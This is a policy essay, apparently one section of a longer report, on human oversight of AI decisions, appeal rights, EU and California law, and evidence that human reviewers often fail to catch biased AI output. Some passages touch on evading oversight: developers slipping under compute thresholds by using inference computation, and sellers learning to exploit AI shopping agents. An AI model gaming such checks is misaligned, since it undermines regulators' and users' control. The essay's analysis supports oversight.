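Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital could keep people comfortable but doubt that it would keep them powerful. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting much richer. Suppose someone's investments grow by 3 per cent a year while AI expands the economy by 30 per cent a year. After 20 years she can afford 1.8 times as much as before, but her share of the economy has fallen to about 1 per cent of what it was.

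The comparison with landowners is not quite fair to investors, because land was the wrong asset for an industrial age. Someone who owned a small piece of every company could keep up with the economy as long as she reinvested most of her income. A public fund that did this for everyone would be a stronger answer than private savings, but the government would have to keep paying out the proceeds, so people would again depend on the political system to protect them. Without such a fund, ownership would do little for a disability claimant who has no savings to invest.

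### Does a peaceful loss of power matter?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad. The investor in the last example is better off than before, even though she matters much less to the economy. Many citizens of small countries live very well despite having almost no influence over the world. If AI systems obtained most of the world's wealth through trade and left people secure and much richer, it isn't obvious that anyone would have a complaint.

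Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they want. Someone who cares mainly about welfare may reasonably disagree.

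They also worry that relative disempowerment may not stay mild. AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, and people without influence would have no way to change the rules. Small countries are safe partly because larger ones find it useful to trade with them and respect their borders. People would need similar protection that did not depend on their being useful.

For human inclusion, the disagreement is over whether people could still correct mistakes. A society might pay the disability claimant a generous income and treat her kindly for years, until a faulty hospital record cut off her payments. She could fix this without much relative power if she had a reliable right to appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. But if she had that right only because officials once needed her vote or her work, it might be gone by the time she needed it.

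## Which inclusion rules exist now, and do they work?

Most democracies let people appeal if they are refused a benefit, but their appeal systems date from when officials made the original decisions. Rules for automated decisions are newer, and many of the most detailed ones had not taken effect by December 2026.

### European rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, Article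 22 requires "suitable measures" to protect the person but does not specifically mention human intervention. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, so the disability claimant could have a weaker right to human intervention than someone applying for a bank loan.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates another gap, because an agency might try to avoid the rule by having an official click "confirm". European data-protection regulators say the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in its 2023 *Schufa* judgment, which held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. *Better together*, an article on fairness in European AI law, cites this judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger data as establishing a link between fairness and human intervention.

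The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. Article 86 lets an affected person ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A claimant could therefore learn why the agency refused her, and an official could intervene, but neither article entitles her to have the official reconsider.

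The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so lawyers may disagree about whether claimants can use it before December 2027.

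The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The Act describes human oversight in general terms, and a developer who follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025, and the Commission proposed the postponement a month later. Waiting might spare agencies from buying oversight tools that do not match the eventual standards.

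However, the Act's grace period also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems qualify. If employers replace their recruitment software every eight years, at a steady rate, about a sixth of them will do so during the 16-month postponement. What they buy may stay outside the rules until its next major redesign. Public authorities have less freedom, because the original Act required them to bring their older systems into line by August 2030.

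### California's rule on dismissals

California's new rule covers fewer decisions but will apply sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

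The employee must receive a written notice with contact details for a person who can tell her more. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the case goes to court and it is clear that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to show that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. This helps employees, who usually cannot see how their employer reached a decision.

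But the person named in the notice has no duty to reconsider the dismissal. Corroboration is also easier than an independent review, since a manager looking for reasons to dismiss someone may well find them in a long personnel file. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can also award damages and legal fees.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom called it "overly broad" and wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. Those regulations do not apply to automated decisions until January 2027, so he signed the narrower bill before anyone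 could see how well they worked for such decisions.

A related law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Rules that keep exit possible

Two other EU laws make it easier to leave a supplier. The Data Act requires cloud companies to let customers move their data to a rival, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge customers for switching. This would make it cheaper for a benefits agency to switch cloud companies, but it would not make it cheaper to test a new AI model.

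The Digital Markets Act covers very large platforms the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere, and those that control an operating system must give rival services access to the features their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should apply the access rule to AI services on Android phones.

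Both laws could keep one company from locking in its customers, but the claimant is not a customer of the agency's suppliers.

### Did the law come before the technology?

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Related systems already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | Computerised credit scoring, for decades |
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | September 2022 | March 2024, for the first gatekeepers | App stores, from 2008 |
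| AI Act, Article 14 | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, for benefits and hiring | Dutch risk scoring of benefit claims, from 2013; ChatGPT, from November 2022 |
| Data Act, on switching clouds | February 2022 | December 2023 | September 2025 | Large commercial clouds, from 2006 |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | February 2026 | September 2026 | July 2027 | AI advice on layoffs, already common among managers |

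The laws on clouds and app stores came long after a few companies had become dominant. California's law also came after the practice it regulates had begun. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a report that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide which employees to cut.

The EU wrote the AI Act early. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the EU adopted it five months before Anthropic released the agent protocol MCP. But MCP will be three years old when the Act's oversight duties apply. The whole process will have taken more than six and a half years, compared with 17 months for California's much narrower law.

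Article 22 is the clearest example of a law that came before AI agents. Its drafters were thinking of older systems, such as credit scoring, but they described the kind of decision and its effect on a person rather than a particular technology. The article began to apply four and a half years before ChatGPT's release, and it needs no amendment to cover an agent that refuses a disability claim.

### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

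A reviewer can correct a wrong refusal only if the case reaches her, she notices the error and she overrules the system. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of errors that get through each of these steps, the share she corrects is

*a* × *b* × *c*

If each share is 80 per cent, she corrects about half of all errors. If only 10 per cent of the errors reach her, she can correct at most 10 per cent, however well she does the rest of the job.

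*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, uses a small experiment with one language model to illustrate how the choice of which outputs go to a reviewer can matter as much as the reviewer's competence. The experiment did not test any reviewers. A right of appeal does not depend on that choice, because people who appeal bring the error to the reviewer themselves. But many people won't appeal. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 per cent of defendants in debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond at all.

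There is more evidence on whether reviewers notice errors, and much of it is discouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 people add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI systems to predict how people would do, using traits such as age, education and income. One version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both traits out.

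Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair version and a third from the discriminatory one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

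The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this bias, but the discriminatory AI led them to favour men and biased their choices against Italians.

The AI's influence was fairly weak. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But this can still affect many people. If the AI favoured the man in each of 1,000 otherwise balanced pairs, a shift of this size would give 550 places to men and 450 to women. Most participants overruled the AI often, and would have earned more by always following either version. However, the decisions were worth only a few euros, and real recruiters have more information than a short table of traits.

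Other experiments have found stronger influence. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

Judges seem to be more independent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and several studies in which judges often overrode the algorithm. But some overrides may reflect racial bias. The review cites a study in which a minority of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have. An average over all judges would hide the value of these judges.

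Reliance on an algorithm can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. An evaluation in the first few months might therefore overstate the tool's effect.

Much less is known about people who supervise AI agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

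Even if customers often overrule their AI shopping agents, much of the harm may remain. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates online platforms and sellers that learn to exploit these agents. The combined harm is 37.1 per cent on the paper's scale if customers never overrule their agents, and 15.1 per cent if they do so half the time. At override rates of 10 to 20 per cent, which the paper describes as more realistic, harm falls by only 9 to 20 per cent. The simulation also relies on the optimistic assumption that customers who overrule their agents always find the best product.

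### How a nominal reviewer can entrench a system

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks ineffective human review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies nevertheless make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate, because officials can say that a person is in charge.

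Suppose the benefits agency's system refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Reviewers spend ninety seconds on each file and overturn 200 of the wrong refusals. The agency can then truthfully report that its staff confirmed 98 per cent of the system's refusals, although 800 of those were wrong. Anyone who wants to replace the system now has to challenge 9,800 decisions by staff as well as the software.

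The reviewer may also weaken the claimant's legal position. Article 22 would apply if no one reviewed the refusal, because the decision would clearly be "solely" automated. Having a reviewer lets the agency say that a person decided, and the claimant would then have to show that the review was a formality, probably without knowing how long it took. When a refusal is wrong, the supplier can blame the reviewer, and the agency can say it followed the required procedure. As Green argues, this helps both escape responsibility.

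A legislature might also approve an automated system with a human reviewer when it would have rejected the same system without one. Once the agency has closed its old offices and reorganised its staff around the new system, going back is expensive, even if the review clearly does not work. A human-inclusion rule can therefore contribute to the lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring system to select applications for manual checks. Amnesty International found that the officials doing these checks received no information about why an application had scored high, so they had little chance of noticing when the system had selected it for a bad reason.

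Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. Agencies could reasonably object that decisions made entirely by people never had to meet such a demanding standard.

### Time, information and authority

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures reflect bad working conditions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reviewers need to know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, see its limits when they make a decision, and be able to overrule it without hurting their careers. The Dutch case fits this reply, since the officials lacked basic information.

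Worledge and colleagues report that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each request for a debt-collection judgment against someone who has not responded. The court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and each case averages 55 pages and has to meet more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 188 cases that the court had approved, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Human reviewers approved these cases without using AI.

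Law students trained to check the same cases took 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, 30,000 cases would take about 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. The difference is roughly three full-time employees, which seems modest compared with avoiding perhaps a thousand wrongful judgments a year. But the court would need them every year, and the number of cases is rising.

Better information may reduce the time needed to check a case file against legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that assesses each requirement and cites the supporting passages in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those using it were on average 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster per requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, and the researchers were testing their own tool, so it might perform differently in daily use.

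The kind of information seems to matter. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals also saw an explanation of how much each trait had counted for or against an applicant. It showed why the AI favored someone, but not whether it was right. A citation lets a reviewer check the AI's claim against the original document. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people rely on it too much, while explanations people could verify reduced that overreliance.

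The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. It also mentions an experiment in which people kept following an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Since human oversight works in some settings and fails in others, the article argues that the law should require tests of whether it works.

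There is less evidence on authority, because these experiments did not compare reviewers who were free to overrule the system with reviewers who were not. But Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. A benefits official whose manager counts completed files would probably be just as cautious.

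Tools that help reviewers can also become hard to replace. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. If the court came to depend on the assistant, adopting that reading might also require new software and new tests. Worledge and colleagues call technological lock-in an open problem.

Citations would not have helped the disability claimant either. They would have led the reviewer to the hospital record, which was wrong but appeared to justify the refusal. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have had to hear from the claimant, contact the hospital and suspend the decision while she waited for a reply.

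## How can an early rule avoid doing harm?

Lawmakers who act before a technology has settled may regulate the wrong feature, burden small firms more than large ones, or lock in a bad idea. The rule may also be dropped as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Regulating the wrong feature

The EU's AI Act shows how quickly a rule can stop fitting the technology. The 2021 proposal assumed that each AI system would serve a particular purpose. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT undermined that assumption and forced lawmakers to rework the draft. The chapter they added on general-purpose models presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold for reporting duties at 10²⁶.

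Both thresholds relied on the fact that models trained with more computation were generally more capable. Then, in late 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which spend extra computation while they answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on some tests this improved results as much as ten times the training. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold and make up the difference by using more computation when the model runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU nor the US threshold counted that computation.

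In early 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this threatened to break the whole approach. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he said only that it could "potentially undermine" such thresholds, and later data support the milder wording. Ruiloba Portilla found that longer reasoning eventually stops helping, and that models with more training do better at any given length. In one comparison on a science test, models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with about 111,000. That is roughly 14 times as many, although he describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

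The developer saves on training once but pays for the longer answers every time. Suppose it saves $90 million on training by accepting answers that cost 14 cents each instead of 1 cent. After about 700 million answers, the extra running cost cancels the saving. The owner of a popular chatbot would therefore have little reason to avoid the threshold this way, but someone who needed only a few thousand answers, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, would still save money.

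The threshold can also catch too many models. A Commission spokesman told Out-Law in 2025 that many models were probably above it, while the Chinese model DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less computation. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), but as of April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

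*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggests adding unusually heavy computation used to run a model to the training total. This would be hard to count because, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out, several people can run the same agent in parallel, and one agent can reuse results that another has stored. That paper would regulate agents by how far they operate on their own, which is closer to what the disability claimant needs, since a wrong refusal harms her just as much when it comes from a small, cheap model. Training thresholds may still be useful as a first filter for dangerous abilities, as Ansari concludes, but they are a poor way to decide who gets an appeal.

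### Helping the firms that can afford to comply

Many compliance costs are the same for a small firm as for a large one. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the Commission that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the one the AI Act proposal required. The higher figure is 16.5 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million a year, and less than 0.02 per cent for one that takes in €2 billion.

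The GDPR provides some evidence of how a rule can affect competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU users. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

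A dominant firm might lobby for a rule because it would raise smaller rivals' costs, but AI companies' positions on actual bills only partly fit this suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill for the largest models, while Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but in 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors are exempt from them. Anthropic's support could reflect concern about safety, an ability to afford the rules, or both.

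Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that good regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules and how whole industries fare. An industry can do well while its smallest firms close, so his reply only partly answers the worry about incumbents.

If small suppliers were exempt, a firm with ten employees could sell a system that wrongly refuses thousands of people. It would be better to make compliance with an inclusion rule cheap, for instance by publishing free software that any supplier can use. The cost of reviewers rises with the number of cases, so it gives large agencies and suppliers less of an advantage than a fixed cost would.

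### Keeping a rule after its reasons have gone

An early British rule, the Locomotives Act of 1865, required at least three people to attend a steam vehicle on the road, one of them walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The rule made some sense when most other road users had horses, which steam engines frightened. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front. This applied to the first light motor cars too, until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

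The drafters wanted people to be warned, but they wrote a law that required a walker. A law requiring an official to read every refused benefit claim could go wrong in the same way if it stayed in force long after software had become better than officials at finding errors. It would be safer to require the result, a fresh decision from someone who can change the first one, and let agencies improve how they reach it.

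Reopening a bad law does not ensure that legislators will fix it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Digital Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time. This is a little harsh because, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus also added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement tools. But legislators found it easier to postpone the duties on high-risk systems than to agree on what those duties should be.

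### Promises that do not last

Voluntary commitments avoid some of these problems because a company can drop them when they stop making sense, but it can also drop them when they become expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But it also means the commitment no longer holds in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

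In September 2026 six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). None of these measures would give a benefits claimant anyone to appeal to. Signing together reduces each company's fear of falling behind the others, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

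Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, which gives them a reason to comply even when a rival is catching up.

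Legal force helps a rule last, but some legal instruments are easy to undo. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by proposing that decision-makers stop relying on forecasts and choose options that people could correct. He wanted them to ask how soon they would notice a mistake, how much damage it would do in the meantime and how expensive it would be to fix. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he warned against projects with large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and a need for special infrastructure, because these make correction slower or more expensive.

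The idea applies to rules as well as machines. As a rough calculation,

cost of a mistake = yearly damage × (years to notice + years to correct) + cost of correction

Suppose a badly designed appeal procedure does 10 units of damage a year. If officials take three years to notice, the legislature takes five more to amend the law, and the change itself adds 20 units, the total damage is 100. If published test results reveal the flaw within a year, a regulator can amend the procedure in another year, and the change adds 5, the total is 25.

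### Reviews, expiry dates and triggers

Lawmakers often promise to review a rule, but officials don't always follow through. The FCC neglected its reviews of the hearing-aid exemption, while the European Commission did publish the GDPR reports due in May 2020 and May 2024, one and two months late respectively. Officials may also leave a rule unchanged despite having the power to correct it and plenty of advice to do so, as they have with the AI Act's computing threshold.

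A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires unless they renew it. But expiry favours whoever is better organised. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress repeatedly renewed them and they lasted until 2020.

Benefits claimants have little lobbying power. If their right of appeal had to be renewed every five years, with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time, it would have a 41 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. A permanent right with a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting the same 20 years.

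MacAskill nevertheless recommends explicitly temporary commitments in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He would have all major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators reauthorised them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson estimated that about half the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. James Madison objected that regular expiry would put property and other legal rights in doubt.

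MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. He finds temporary terms most compelling where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, and gives the rights of AI systems as an example. People understand the need for some way to correct official mistakes much better than they understand which message format is best for requesting a correction. A legislature could therefore make the right of appeal permanent and let only the technical details expire.

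Legislators can also agree on a rule now and have it take effect only when a technology reaches a certain level of use. Forethought suggests this for space, where limits on using resources might begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. In the earlier calculation of whether to act or wait, such a trigger would make a needless early rule less harmful, because the rule would never take effect if the technology didn't spread. However, agencies may try to stay just below the threshold, and the threshold has to be based on something relevant, as was also true when training computation was the trigger.

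The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of technical standards, with final dates by which the duties would apply regardless. Legislators kept only fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the duties may again take effect before the standards are ready.

### Interfaces and public contracts

A rule about interfaces can survive a change in model design. But interfaces also change, so the law should describe what a request must achieve and leave the format to a specification that a regulator can update in numbered versions. In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson (2025) praises NIST for borrowing version numbers from software in its AI risk management framework, and advises governments to apply existing law first. Most benefits systems already have a right of appeal, so a new rule may only need to make that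 right usable.

Public agencies can test a requirement in their own contracts before a legislature imposes it on everyone. If a clause works badly, the agency can leave it out of the next contract. The OSI mandate failed partly because agencies could buy the required products and never use them, so a contract should tie payment to reviews people actually receive. Contracts bind only suppliers that want public work, and they cannot help someone whose agency does not want to include her.

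### Who should write the details?

Mueller and Yoo favour private standards bodies, in which companies, researchers and civil-society groups develop voluntary standards by consensus. They argue that these bodies can move faster than governments. Amending a regulation can take years, and officials often learn of a new technique well after engineers have developed it. But the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act missed their deadline. Mueller and Yoo also warn that a standard written before anyone has tested it in practice may give only an illusion of safety.

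Their case on expertise is stronger. New AI researchers with doctorates can earn up to $800,000 in the private sector, which few public agencies could match. But the people who build models may know little about how disability claims go wrong. Claimants and caseworkers know this, but they would need money and time to attend the meetings.

Private bodies do worst on accountability. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists, while civil-society groups struggle to take part. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which such groups make up 15 per cent of participants. Even if most of them objected to a proposal, the body could declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each category of participant. They also point out that companies lobby legislatures too. They expect public anger to deter firms from choosing weak standards,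 but few people would ever hear that a protocol lacked a message for requesting review.

To keep people included, a legislature could decide who owes a duty to whom and ask a standards body to write the format. A public regulator should be able to reject the format if it does not work for claimants.

### A model rule for the benefits office

The following rule combines several of these designs. Its numbers are only illustrative.

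1. The rule applies to a public agency once automated systems make or recommend more than 1,000 benefit refusals in any twelve months, whatever model or protocol it uses.
2. Every interface through which the agency accepts claims from software must accept a request for human review. The request suspends the refusal and sends the file to a person who can hear the claimant, check records with their source and overturn the decision. The regulator publishes free software for sending and receiving requests.
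3. Anyone can make the same request by telephone, by post or at a staffed counter, without using AI.
4. Every three months, an independent inspector submits 200 test claims with known errors, half by each route. The agency passes if at least 190 reach a reviewer within five working days and reviewers correct at least 160. If it fails, it may not issue automated refusals until it passes.
5. Every three years, the regulator publishes a review and updates the message format, the trigger and the test. If it misses the date, all existing duties continue and no agency may automate any new type of claim.

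The sample is large enough that luck matters little. An agency that normally got 90 per cent of requests to a reviewer in time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of meeting the target of 190, while one that normally managed 97 per cent would have about a 96 per cent chance.

The inspector has to be independent because the agency controls the systems. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but that their readiness depended on the model operator's cooperation. The test claims would also have to look real, or reviewers might check them more carefully than they check real claims.

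| Possible failure | How the rule limits it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the wrong technology | It names no model design and no amount of computation | Software might discourage people from applying, which would produce no refusal to count |
| It protects large firms | The duty falls on the agency, and the software is free | Small suppliers still have to adapt and test their products |
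| It entrenches a bad idea | The regulator updates the details every three years | Only the legislature can change the basic choice of a human reviewer |
| It does not last | It has legal force, and a missed review does not end it | A later legislature can repeal it or cut the budget for reviewers |

The rule largely avoids the first failure, reduces the next two, and does much less about the last. Agencies that want to automate more claims would have a reason to press the regulator to finish its review on time, but just as good a reason to lobby for repeal. A budget cut would be harder for the public to notice than a repeal, although the quarterly tests should reveal it once requests stopped reaching reviewers in time.
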